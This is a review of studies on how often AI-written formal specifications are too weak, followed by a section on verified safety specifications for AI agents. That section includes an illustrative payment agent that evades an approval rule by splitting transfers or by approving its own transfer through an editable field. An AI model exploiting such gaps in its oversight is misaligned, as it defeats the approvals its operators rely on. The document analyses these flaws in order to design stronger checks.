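Results on statements written by models are less encouraging. Amster and colleagues report that back-translation did worse than a direct judge in *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which used Lean statements labelled by hand. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.65 for back-translation and 0.85 for the direct judge. Amster and colleagues also note that a judge in Agarwal and colleagues' test bed missed a quarter of the failures found by running the specifications. Feng and colleagues' judge also passed seven faulty contracts.

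### What people notice

In an experiment in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people judged whether temporal-logic rules would guarantee that a team of robots won a game of capture the flag. Each person saw 30 cases and chose one of three answers: the rules guarantee a win, they allow a loss, or no plan can satisfy them. The participants were right 45% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%.

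Participants were better at approving good specifications than at rejecting bad ones. When a specification was too weak, meaning that it allowed the team to lose, they gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan instead of checking whether every permitted plan would win.

People familiar with formal methods scored higher on average, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Replacing the symbols with English or showing the rules as a decision tree didn't improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. So translating a formula into English may not be enough to help a person notice what it leaves out.

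Weak and wrong requirements are hard to spot even when they are written in plain language. In *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?* (2017), people wrote test cases from requirements that contained mistakes. Nobody noticed one of the mistakes, which concerned mandatory manual checks by a case handler. Another mistake was noticed by 80%, but only 47% explicitly corrected it. People who had been introduced to the underlying business process did about as well as those who hadn't.

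Long specifications are harder to check. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), carried out at Bosch, a software architect called checking many items one by one "time-consuming and error-prone".

Judging single examples may be easier. When Z3 finds that two drafts differ, it can return an input and an output that one accepts and the other rejects. For the falling-list task, this could be the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] with the result −1. A person can reject that result without reading either formula. For the task about rotated words, they only need to decide what should happen when the second word is empty. With ARTEMIS, a tool by Mendoza and colleagues (2026), users similarly accept or reject runs on which candidate temporal formulas differ.

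Evidence that people judge examples better than formulas is indirect. Siu and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people decided whether a single run satisfied a temporal formula. These participants were more accurate than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, but they had been trained in the logic and had two answers to choose from instead of three. The participants also found it harder to recognise runs that broke the formula than runs that satisfied it. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs alongside specifications and asking them which of several specifications is valid, but they didn't test either idea.

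Comparing drafts produces an example only where the drafts differ. If every draft in the falling-list task accepted −1 for all lists, the solver would find no difference and the person would have nothing to judge. It also helps to ask the person for the right output rather than which draft is better, because both drafts may be wrong. That output then becomes a test that every later draft has to pass.

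## How often specifications written by AI models are too weak

Published studies have found that anywhere from none to almost all AI-written specifications are too weak. The studies use different models, languages, tasks and definitions of weakness, so a rate means little unless you know how weakness was tested.

The highest rates come from *Verified but Vacuous*. Vempaty and colleagues object that researchers often report a single figure, the share of generated programs that a verifier accepts. They measure three levels instead, each only on the programs that passed the level before:

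- *Acceptance*: the verifier accepts the program.
- *Binding*: the program's contract refers to the stated specification.
- *Fidelity*: the specification matches the request.

### The binding check

The binding level applies to pipelines that write two Dafny files for each task. One file states the specification as named predicates, such as `MaxCorrect(nums, result)`, and the other contains the program. Dafny doesn't require the program's contract to mention the predicate. The binding check therefore parses both files and accepts a method only if

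1. its contract has at least one `ensures` clause, and
2. at least one of these clauses names a predicate or function that the specification file defines.

The check uses no solver and takes less than ten milliseconds. For the maximum program, it would give these results:

| Contract of the method | Binding check | Is the contract too weak? |
|---|---|---|
| No `ensures` clause | rejects | yes |
| `ensures result >= 0` | rejects | yes |
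| The exact contract, written out in full | rejects | no |
| `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)`, defined as the exact contract | accepts | no |
| `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)`, defined as `result >= 0` | accepts | yes |

The check looks only for the predicate's name, so it rejects a perfect contract that doesn't use the predicate and accepts a contract whose predicate barely constrains the result. It would even accept `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result) || true`. Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference doesn't prove a contract is empty.

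### Verified programs without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues applied the check to a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025. In that pipeline, a language model writes a Dafny program, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues reran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of Python tasks, with ten attempts per task.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
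|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Attempts that verified | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Verified attempts with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Verified attempts that pass the binding check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the verified attempts had no postcondition. Another 3.4% had one that named no predicate from the specification file.

Dafny still proved some things about these programs, such as that they terminate, but it didn't prove that they return the right answer, because their contracts didn't specify it. Claude Opus 4.7 left it out because it copied the form of the example in the pipeline's prompt. That example is a method with no postcondition, together with a test program that contains `expect` statements. Dafny assumes that `expect` statements hold during the proof and checks them only when the program runs.

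The prompt never asked for postconditions, so 94.7% is a poor estimate of how often the model would omit them if asked to include them. Vempaty and colleagues attribute the figure to the metric rather than the pipeline. They tested only one model with this prompt, so they can't separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

Most of the programs were correct anyway. On HumanEval, about 1,520 of the 1,640 attempts passed the standard tests, but only 1,270 passed the larger HumanEval+ test suite. Dafny had verified 1,625 of the attempts, so at least 355 verified programs gave a wrong answer on some test.

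On HumanEval, 80.2% of attempts with a postcondition passed the tests, compared with 94.2% of attempts without one. The pass rate for attempts with a postcondition was also lower on the other two sets, but by less. Writing a contract might make the model's code worse, or the model might write contracts mainly for harder tasks. Vempaty and colleagues don't claim to know which.

A high proof rate can hide weak specifications in other languages too. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) compared three language models with two rule-based tools on 355 C programs. The rule-based tools had the highest average proof rate, but they add only conditions such as "this index is within the array" and never state what a function should compute. Some of the models' annotations were valid but trivially true, though the paper doesn't give a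 rate.

### Contracts that name the right predicate and still fail

Vempaty and colleagues also have a pipeline, VCG, in which seven AI agents plan, specify, write and prove each program. VCG runs the binding check while it repairs proofs, so all 18,008 of its verified components pass. To measure fidelity, the team translated the verified programs into Rust and ran them on tests withheld from the pipeline.

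| Tasks | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

These percentages are an imperfect measure of weak specifications. A verified program can fail a test even if its contract is exact, because the fault may be in the translation to Rust, the code that connects the program to the tests, or the tests themselves. A program with a weak contract can also pass every test, because the tests check only the program's behavior. For example, a correct program for finding a maximum would pass even if its contract were only `result >= 0`.

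Vempaty and colleagues checked the contracts directly with Post2Exe, a check from the VeriContest benchmark that runs the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Of the 1,316 VeriContest attempts that had verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) passed Post2Exe and VeriContest's three other checks. One of those three concerns the precondition, so some of the 59% that failed may still have a sound postcondition.

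### Contracts compared with the original

Checking against a contract that a person wrote can identify weakness more directly. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) used 303 C functions that already had verified contracts. They removed most of each function's specification and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write whatever was needed by VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manage memory through pointers. At least two researchers then compared each model-written contract with the behaviour that the input described.

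The models received each function in three versions: with an English description, a formal contract, or a formal contract plus details that the proof requires. They produced 909 outputs for each version.

| What the model received | Equivalent | Stronger | Weaker | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Formal contract | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Formal contract with proof details | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |

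Overall, 116 of the 2,727 contracts (4%) were too weak. But in two-thirds of the 2,727 cases, the model was given a formal contract and only had to leave it unchanged. When it had to formalise an English description, 12.5% of the contracts were too weak, which is the more relevant figure for anyone who drafts specifications from a request.

Even this figure is uncertain. The researchers initially disagreed about more than 275 contracts, mostly because the English descriptions were ambiguous. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.38. The rate also covers all drafts, though VeriFast accepted only 31.4% of them.

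### Contracts tested on buggy programs

In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) had models write Python contracts from a function's signature and description. They first tested whether each contract avoided false alarms, meaning that its precondition admitted only valid inputs and its postcondition accepted the right output for each of them. They then ran a verifier on buggy versions of the function, which ChatGPT wrote, and counted a contract as strong enough if the verifier found a violation in every version.

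Of the contracts GPT-5 wrote, 39.5% passed both tests. Not all of the other 60.5% are too weak, because a contract also fails if it raises false alarms. The pass rate depends on which bugs ChatGPT wrote.

Richter and Wehrheim give an example of a weak specification for a function that should return the largest prime factor of n. The postcondition, from earlier work by Endres and colleagues, requires only that the result divides n and that no whole number from 2 up to the square root of the result divides the result. For n = 15 the right answer is 5, but the postcondition also accepts 3. It accepts 1 as well, because there are no whole numbers from 2 up to the square root of 1, so a program that always returns 1 satisfies it.

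### Zero weak specifications in two studies

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested six models on the 164 HumanEval tasks. Each model received a task's description and code, and wrote a specification in the proof assistant Rocq. A prover model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then tried to prove that the specification accepts every correct output, of which there were about 756 per task. For each specification that passed, it tried to prove that the specification accepts any of ten wrong outputs, produced by altered copies of the program. Rocq checks every proof, so a single proof that a specification accepts a wrong output establishes that it is too weak.

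The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28.05% of the tasks and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.22%. Every failure occurred because a specification didn't compile or the prover couldn't show that it accepts a correct output, so the failure rates don't measure how many specifications were too weak. Across the six models, 107 specifications accepted all the correct outputs, and the prover never showed that any of them accepts a wrong one.

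Yang and colleagues attribute this to the large number of tests and the simplicity of the tasks. But the prover was also limited. It attempted a proof for a wrong output only if it first predicted that one was possible, and it could confirm all the right outputs for only 50 of the 164 specifications that human experts had written and reviewed. The 107 specifications are therefore the ones with the easiest proofs, and they are probably also simpler than average.

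Faria and colleagues also found no weak contracts among the 108 Dafny problems that their models solved. Weak contracts are possible for tasks like these, since four of the problems come from the collection in which Amaral and colleagues had found some. But every solution first had to pass the test assertions described earlier, which had rejected some attempts with weak contracts, so the result doesn't show how often models write weak contracts without those tests.

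### When the program is wrong

The studies above mostly start from a correct program or from no program. In practice, people want a specification because they don't know whether their program is correct, and a model that reads a faulty program may write a contract that the faulty program satisfies.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 1,403 C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, 903 of which give wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro received the English task and a program, without any hint that the program might be wrong, and wrote a contract for Frama-C to check. A faithful contract should make the proof fail on a wrong program, so if the proof succeeds, the contract does not rule out the error.

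The researchers sort these contracts into two groups by running the program on up to 40 test cases while a tool checks the contract. A contract is *weak* if the wrong answers satisfy it, and *misled* if it matches the faulty program's behavior. For GPT-5.5, about 82% of the contracts that let an error through were misled. Both groups are too weak in the sense used so far, because both let a wrong program count as verified.

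The category names may not match the causes, however. A contract counts as misled if it stops the program on most of the inputs with wrong answers, or on too many of the inputs with right ones. But Frama-C has proved that the postcondition holds on every input the precondition admits, so if the contract stops the program, the most likely reason is that the precondition excludes the input. A postcondition that describes the program's wrong behaviour would never stop the program, and the contract would count as weak. The 82% may therefore mostly reflect preconditions that exclude the difficult inputs.

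Wang, Chen and colleagues also had the model work out the contract from the English task before it saw the code. Even with this step and further rounds of revision with an AI judge, some contracts let errors through.

### Translating tests into theorems

Property-based tests seem a good source of specifications because programmers have already written down what should be true. Such a test states a property, for example that a sorting function's output is in order, and checks it on many random inputs. In *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 translated Python tests into Lean theorems for other models to prove. The agents succeeded with 2,623 of 7,413 tests and produced 9,415 samples, averaging about eight theorems each.

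Some theorems were trivial because an agent couldn't work out what a function returns and gave the result the type `Unit`, which has only one value. The theorem that the function returns that value is then true whatever the function does. The pipeline searches for this pattern and removes it. In 41% of the remaining samples, the function is only a placeholder in Lean, so a proof of the theorem would show little about any actual code.

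Dougherty and colleagues score the quality of each translation from 0 to 1 by comparing its structure with that of the test, such as how many parameters and assertions carry over. The median is 0.65, which doesn't mean that 65% of the theorems are faithful. Missing information can also lead to a high score. One of the five components measures how much of the code that the test depends on appears in the translation, and it is automatically 1 if the pipeline found no such code, which happened in 40.3% of the samples.

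In one sample, which scored 0.75, the translation differs greatly from the original test. The Python test concerns a collection of public alerts stored in a dictionary, so a new alert replaces any old one with the same reference, and a cancellation deletes an entry. The Lean version uses a list that only grows, and its alerts have no content. Its theorem states that adding a list of alerts one by one gives back the same list. This is true and easy to prove, but it does not cover replacement or deletion. The agent had not seen the collection's code or the rule, elsewhere in the test, that no two alerts share a reference.

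### Obvious properties in design specifications

All these rates are for specifications of single functions, and the evidence for whole designs is more anecdotal. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) that almost every AI-written specification he sees contains only obvious properties. He examines a project with specifications in Alloy and TLA+, two languages for modelling designs.

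The Alloy file describes when a computer may import a data snapshot from another. It defines `canImport` as "the policy allows unsigned imports, or the snapshot is signed". It then asserts that a computer can't import an unsigned snapshot if the policy doesn't allow unsigned imports. The assertion repeats the definition, so it is true of every design. The file also doesn't compile, so its author evidently never ran the check.

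In the TLA+ file, the step that handles a malicious payload sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block". The property to verify is that `decision` is "block" whenever `gadgetDetected` is true. Wayne says properties like these fail only because of simple slips, such as forgetting to update a variable. Formal methods are most valuable for subtle properties, which fail because of concurrency or errors that are several steps apart.

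The vacuity check described earlier would flag the Alloy assertion, because once `canImport` is expanded into its definition, the assertion still holds when "signed" is replaced everywhere with an arbitrary value. The TLA+ rule verifies almost nothing, but it would pass the check as long as the design can detect a payload and can also make a decision other than "block", because each half of the rule then affects whether the rule holds.

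Wayne gives no counts, and he notes some contrary evidence. Cheng Huang, an experienced specifier, used a model to write a much harder rule, that a read never returns an older version of the data than one already committed. But Huang's system already had a complete specification in another language. Wayne and a client tried and failed to get Claude to write a good liveness property, which states that something must eventually happen. Wayne wrote this in March 2026 and warned that it might be out of date by June.

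### Why the rates don't combine

| Study | Models | Language | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vempaty and colleagues, reproduced pipeline | Claude Opus 4.7 | Dafny | verified HumanEval attempts with no postcondition | 94.7% |
| Vempaty and colleagues, own pipeline | Claude Opus 4.7 | Dafny, then Rust | verified attempts that fail hidden tests | 11.48% and 14.82% |
| *Spec-Harness* | language models, and the older tool Houdini | Java | verified contracts that reject fewer than three-quarters of wrong outputs | 59.9% |
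| Richter and Wehrheim | GPT-5 | Python | contracts that raise false alarms or miss a buggy version | 60.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | C, for VeriFast | contracts from English that are weaker than the original | 12.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | six models | Rocq | specifications that accept all right outputs and provably accept a wrong one | 0 of 107 |
| Faria and colleagues | several, including Claude Opus 4.5 | Dafny | solved problems with a contract that is too weak | 0 of 108 |

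Averaging these figures would be meaningless. Fan and colleagues count every draft, while the *Spec-Harness* figure covers only verified contracts, which may be weaker because weak contracts are easier to prove. Richter and Wehrheim's 60.5% includes both contracts that are too weak and contracts that are too strong.

The rate depends on the test, even on the same programs. Of VCG's 1,545 verified attempts on VeriContest, none failed the binding check and 229 (15%) failed the hidden tests. Another 781 passed the hidden tests but failed at least one of VeriContest's four checks, which brings the share of faulty attempts to 65%.

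Whether a contract counts as strong can also depend on how the mutants were generated. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for postconditions in Python and Java, uses both mutants generated by fixed rules and mutants written by a language model. In one Python setting and one Java setting, about 20% of the postconditions that rejected every mutant from one source missed at least one from the other. A study that used only the first source would have counted these postconditions as strong.

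### Whether newer models do better

Only a comparison on the same tasks with the same test can show improvement. Yang and colleagues tested older and newer models from two companies on the 164 HumanEval tasks:

| Model | Specifications that compile | Specifications that pass all tests | Share of compiling specifications that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 25 | 23% |
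| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 24 | 24% |

Most of the newer models' progress came from writing valid Rocq far more often. Among the specifications that compiled, the share that passed rose for Anthropic's models but fell slightly for OpenAI's, and the counts for the older models are small. The prover never showed that a specification was too weak, so it is unclear from these figures whether weak specifications became less common.

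Fan and colleagues found that, of 909 contracts per model, 56 by GPT-4o, 43 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 17 by Gemini 2.5 Pro were too weak. The oldest model did worst and the newest did best, but the three come from different companies and came out within about a year of each other. Gemini also wrote more contracts that were stronger than the original (72, compared with 44 for GPT-4o and 30 for Claude), so it may have written fewer weak ones partly because it tends to add conditions.

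Neither comparison includes a model released in 2026. Vempaty and colleagues used only Claude Opus 4.7. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, but the earlier model is also smaller and cheaper, so a difference between the two could come from size as much as from age. It is therefore still unclear whether the latest models write weak specifications less often.

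## Applying the checks to a safety specification

Some researchers want to use specifications and proofs to stop AI systems from causing harm. A specification would define which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier would have to show that the AI system will cause only those effects before the system could act. If the specification is too weak, a harmful action can satisfy it and be proved acceptable.

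### What the proposals ask for

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes designs with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier guarantees that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and the specification should express how much risk a society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

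"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks kinds of specification by how much safety each would give if people could build it. Level 0 is no specification, and level 7 covers everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. At level 5, AI systems write the parts of a larger specification and people audit every part. The paper also predicts that AI will suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ.

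The UK's Safeguarded AI programme grew out of the same ideas. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds it with £59m, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees and to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

That plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving so quickly that training specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now runs until the end of 2027 and focuses on open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to model and verify systems, starting with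 cybersecurity.

Specifications matter at least as much in the new plan. As AI agents take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds work on tools that help people and AI write specifications together and help people audit them by exposing edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### How a safety specification differs from a program contract

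The exact contract for the maximum program allows one output for each input. A safety specification deliberately allows many actions. For example, an agent that pays a company's bills can pay them in many acceptable orders. A check that looks for a second acceptable output, like LeetProof's, would flag every safety specification. The tester needs examples of forbidden actions instead.

There is usually no correct system to compare a safety specification with. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) addresses this problem for medical devices, whose written requirements rarely come with a trusted formal version. Its method uses a solver to check whether the requirements can all hold together, and compares independently written formalisations. Claims about AI models are also hard to test. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante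 and colleagues (2026) found 56 safety claims in the documentation of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only 29 could be tested by sending prompts to the model, and an existing benchmark contained a relevant prompt for 17 of those.

Nobody can list all the harms in advance, especially for systems with a broad task, so a set of forbidden examples can cover only the harms that somebody thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

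A safety specification is easier to get right in one respect, because it needs to be right in only one direction. Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out in *Safe Autoformalization* that an enforced rule must be sufficient, meaning that it admits only acceptable behaviour. It may also reject some acceptable behaviour, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. An assumption about someone else's system must err in the other direction, claiming no more than that system guarantees.

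### A payment agent with three flaws

The following example is an illustration and doesn't describe a real product. A company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and its policy is that every transfer over $10,000 has been approved. In the state model, the agent requests a transfer of some amount, and `approved` starts as false. For amounts over $10,000, the payment software waits for an approval, which sets `approved` to true. Then the money moves, and `transfer` is true at that step. The specification is

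AG(transfer ∧ amount > 10,000 → approved)

To keep the model small, its author lets the agent request only amounts from $1,000 to $5,000. The rule that every transfer over $10,000 must be approved then passes because no such transfer occurs. Vacuity detection replaces `approved` with `false`, which turns the rule into "no transfer is over $10,000". That rule also holds, so the tool reports a vacuous pass. Trying to prove `false` from the assumptions would not detect the problem, because the assumptions are consistent. The author corrects the model by allowing amounts up to $20,000.

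**Split transfers.** The agent sends a supplier $6,000 and another $6,000 an hour later, a tactic banks call structuring. Neither transfer is over $10,000, so the rule allows both without approval.

Vacuity detection now finds nothing wrong, because removing any part of the rule produces one that the model violates. Without `approved`, the rule would forbid large transfers altogether. Without the condition on the amount, it would require approval for small transfers too. Without `transfer`, it would require approval as soon as the agent makes a request.

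Mutation also gives a reassuring result. If we delete the approval step from the payment software, the model can send $15,000 without approval, which violates the rule. A mutant that asks for approval only above $15,000 also violates it, so the score for these two mutants is 100%. Neither can expose the flaw, because the software never adds up transfers, so there is no such step to delete.

A forbidden example does expose it. The rule should reject the run with two payments of $6,000, but it doesn't. This check works only if someone has already thought of splitting a payment. A second draft can also help if its author works from the purpose of the policy and writes a rule about each supplier's daily total. A solver could then return the two payments as a case where the drafts differ. If both authors translate the policy sentence word for word, the drafts will agree, because the flaw is already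 in the English.

**Self-approval.** The payment software stores `approved` as a field in the request record, which the agent can edit. The agent can therefore approve its own $15,000 transfer. The model has one step that sets `approved` to true and doesn't represent who takes it.

No check within this model can detect the problem, because a run in which the agent approves its own transfer looks exactly like one in which a manager approves it. For the same reason, we can't write the forbidden example. Someone who tries to write it may notice that the model doesn't record who approved a transfer, and this is probably the best chance of finding the flaw.

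To show the self-approval formally, we have to add a variable `approver`, let the agent edit the record, and change the end of the rule to `approver = manager`. The model checker then returns a run in which the agent requests a transfer, approves it and sends the money. If we change only the model, the old rule still holds. Even then, we could spot the self-approval by reading a witness for the old rule, and a mutant that sets the flag without waiting for the manager would survive.

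| Check | Missing amounts | Split transfers | Self-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent assumptions | silent | silent | silent |
| Vacuity detection | flags it | silent | silent |
| Coverage of `approved` | flags it (0%) | lists every small transfer as uncovered | silent |
| Mutant without the approval step | flags it (mutant survives) | silent | silent |
| Forbidden example | silent, because the rule itself is right | exposes it if someone thinks of splitting | cannot be written in the model |
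| Independent draft of the rule | silent | exposes it if the draft counts totals | silent if the drafts share a vocabulary |
| Model that records who approves | silent | silent | exposes it once the rule names the manager |

Vacuity detection, coverage and the mutant all catch the missing amounts, which are probably the easiest of the three mistakes to make by accident. None of them identifies either flaw that an agent could exploit. Coverage gives at most a hint about split transfers, because the harmful payments are on the same list as every ordinary small payment.

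Missing vocabulary is a problem outside this example too. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that compares temporal formulas from several generators, did well on standard benchmarks, but its developers found that the main limitation on driving law was a lack of propositions for the concepts the law covers.

### Moving from strict drafts to looser ones

Acar and Goldweber, who work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), have a method for choosing among drafts that suits rules someone will enforce. A solver first orders the drafts by strictness. For the payment agent, the drafts might be:

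1. Every transfer has approval.
2. Every transfer that takes the day's total for a supplier over $10,000 has approval.
3. Every transfer over $10,000 has approval.

The drafts run from strictest to loosest, and each implies the next. The search starts with the strictest draft that a language model judges sufficient for the policy, then considers looser drafts one at a time. For each one, the method computes exactly which cases the looser draft would newly admit and asks the model whether they satisfy the policy.

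Moving from draft 1 to draft 2 allows unapproved transfers that keep the total at or below $10,000, which the company accepts. Moving to draft 3 also allows unapproved transfers that take the total over $10,000, even though no single transfer exceeds that amount. The two $6,000 payments are an example, so the method leads to the right question even if nobody has thought of split payments. But this works only if some draft counts totals and the model takes the policy's purpose into account. If it reads the policy sentence literally, it will accept draft 3.

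If the model wrongly refuses a step, the company gets a stricter rule than it needs. Only a wrong acceptance can let a violation through. Acar and Goldweber prove that if the model never wrongly accepts, the chosen rule is sufficient for the policy however poor the drafts are, though poor drafts may leave only a rule that forbids everything.

In tests on security properties of AWS's own cloud services, the method chose a sufficient formula in all 20 cases that experts judged. A majority vote chose a formula that was too weak in 25% of cases. So did the same model when it judged each draft as a whole, without the ordering, and it rejected every draft in another 30%. With 20 cases, a perfect result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Among 152 further statements, the researchers confirmed three choices that were too weak, which is a lower bound because they inspected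 only the cases that an AI judge had flagged.

### Tools that turn written policy into rules

AWS already sells a tool that drafts formal rules from documents. A customer uploads a document, such as a handbook on parental leave, and language models turn it into a policy made of variables and logical rules. The tool then checks a chatbot's answers against the policy. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that every new policy comes with a report that links each rule to statements in the document and gives scores for coverage and accuracy. The tool reports its findings but doesn't block answers, so the customer's software has to act on them.

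A separate quality report flags rules that contradict each other, variables and values that no rule uses, and groups of rules that share no variables. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* doesn't list missing rules, overly permissive rules or missing variables among the problems the report flags. Customers find those when a test returns "valid" for an answer they know is wrong. In one example, the handbook requires at least 12 months of service for leave, but the drafted rule grants leave to every full-time employee.

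Fixing a flagged problem can weaken the policy. One of AWS's examples has two conflicting rules:

- If an employee is full-time, the employee is eligible for leave.
- If an employee has six months of service or less, the employee is not eligible.

The suggested repair merges the rules into "if an employee is full-time and has more than six months of service, the employee is eligible". This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the only rule that excluded new employees. If a chatbot tells someone with three months of service that they are eligible, the tool would rate the answer as possibly true, because the merged rule doesn't contradict it. The second rule alone would have shown the answer to be false. The contracts for shared elements and rotated arrays also used "if" where they needed "if and only if".

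AWS's documentation also contains a case like the self-approval flaw. If a policy has no variable for whether a doctor's note is fake, the tool may accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note".

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses from language models, but that figure doesn't cover any of these faults. It is about a chatbot's answers, and a tool could reach it with a policy that misses half the handbook. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) acknowledged that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

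Cedar, a language for access rules that AWS developed, allows stronger checks. A Cedar policy decides which requests to permit. Each request specifies who is asking, what they want to do, what they want to do it to, and in what circumstances. Cedar's symbolic compiler can decide whether one policy permits everything that another permits. If it doesn't, the compiler returns a request that the second policy permits and the first doesn't. Unlike a test suite, this comparison covers every possible request.

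*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses the compiler to check policies that language models write. Before any policy exists, a model translates each sentence of the requirements into a small condition, which a person or another model approves. The tool rejects conditions that allow every request or none, much like a vacuity check. It then combines the approved conditions into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow.

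In one example, a musician shares an album with her band and producer, and nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the policy, the compiler returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The ceiling forbids this request, so the model has to tighten the policy.

But the ceiling depends on the vocabulary. If a draft represented the band by giving users the role "band member", members of any band could download the album. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues note that no later check can catch this mistake, so a reviewer has to find it in the vocabulary.

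For 200 requirements, there was a trusted policy to compare with. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the trusted one in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar finished 197 of the policies, so 19 passed every floor and ceiling but still differed from the trusted version. Some of those 19 may be too strict rather than too weak.

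In a test on 316 requests from three sets of real requirements, AutoCedar failed on 48. Its vocabulary could not express 46 of them, and its policies decided the other two incorrectly, although some of the source requirements were unclear.

| Weakness | AWS's Automated Reasoning checks | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory rules | quality report | compiler finds conditions that can't hold together |
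| Rule that has no effect | reports unused variables and values | rejects conditions that allow everything or nothing |
| Policy that permits too much | a failed test | compiler compares it with the ceiling |
| Wrong or missing vocabulary | a failed test | reports missing parts that a condition needs; a reviewer must find wrong ones |

The payment rule would be safer in Cedar in one respect. Every Cedar request includes who is making it, so a policy can let only managers approve. Split transfers would still get through unless the payment software included the day's total in each request.

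### Whether such specifications can work

The case for safety specifications is strongest for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers routinely write them for controllers, such as a rule that a robot never collides with anything. They list others that people could write soon, including a rule that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. A rule may also be easy to state for a whole system even when it is hard to state for a part. People can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, though nobody can define exactly which camera images show one. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

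Doubts arise when a task's harms are hard to define. People can replace "harm" with something measurable, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the substitute may stop tracking harm once a system optimises against it. In the payment rule, for example, "a transfer over $10,000" is a good sign that a lot of money is leaving the company, until an agent has a reason to split its payments.

A safety specification, unlike an open-ended score, can be satisfied completely, so a system has nothing to gain from pushing it further. This helps against systems that would pursue the specification itself, but it doesn't remove the pressure from other goals. An agent told to pay every invoice today has a reason to avoid waiting for a manager's approval, even if it gets nothing for satisfying the approval rule.

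Critics also argue that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that a system is safe in the model for n steps, the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this gives only 37%, while ε = 0.01% gives 90%. The calculation works for errors that occur by chance, but not for the self-approval flaw, because an agent that finds the flaw can use it whenever it likes. In that case ε has to cover the steps the agent chooses, and nobody can estimate it from ordinary operation.

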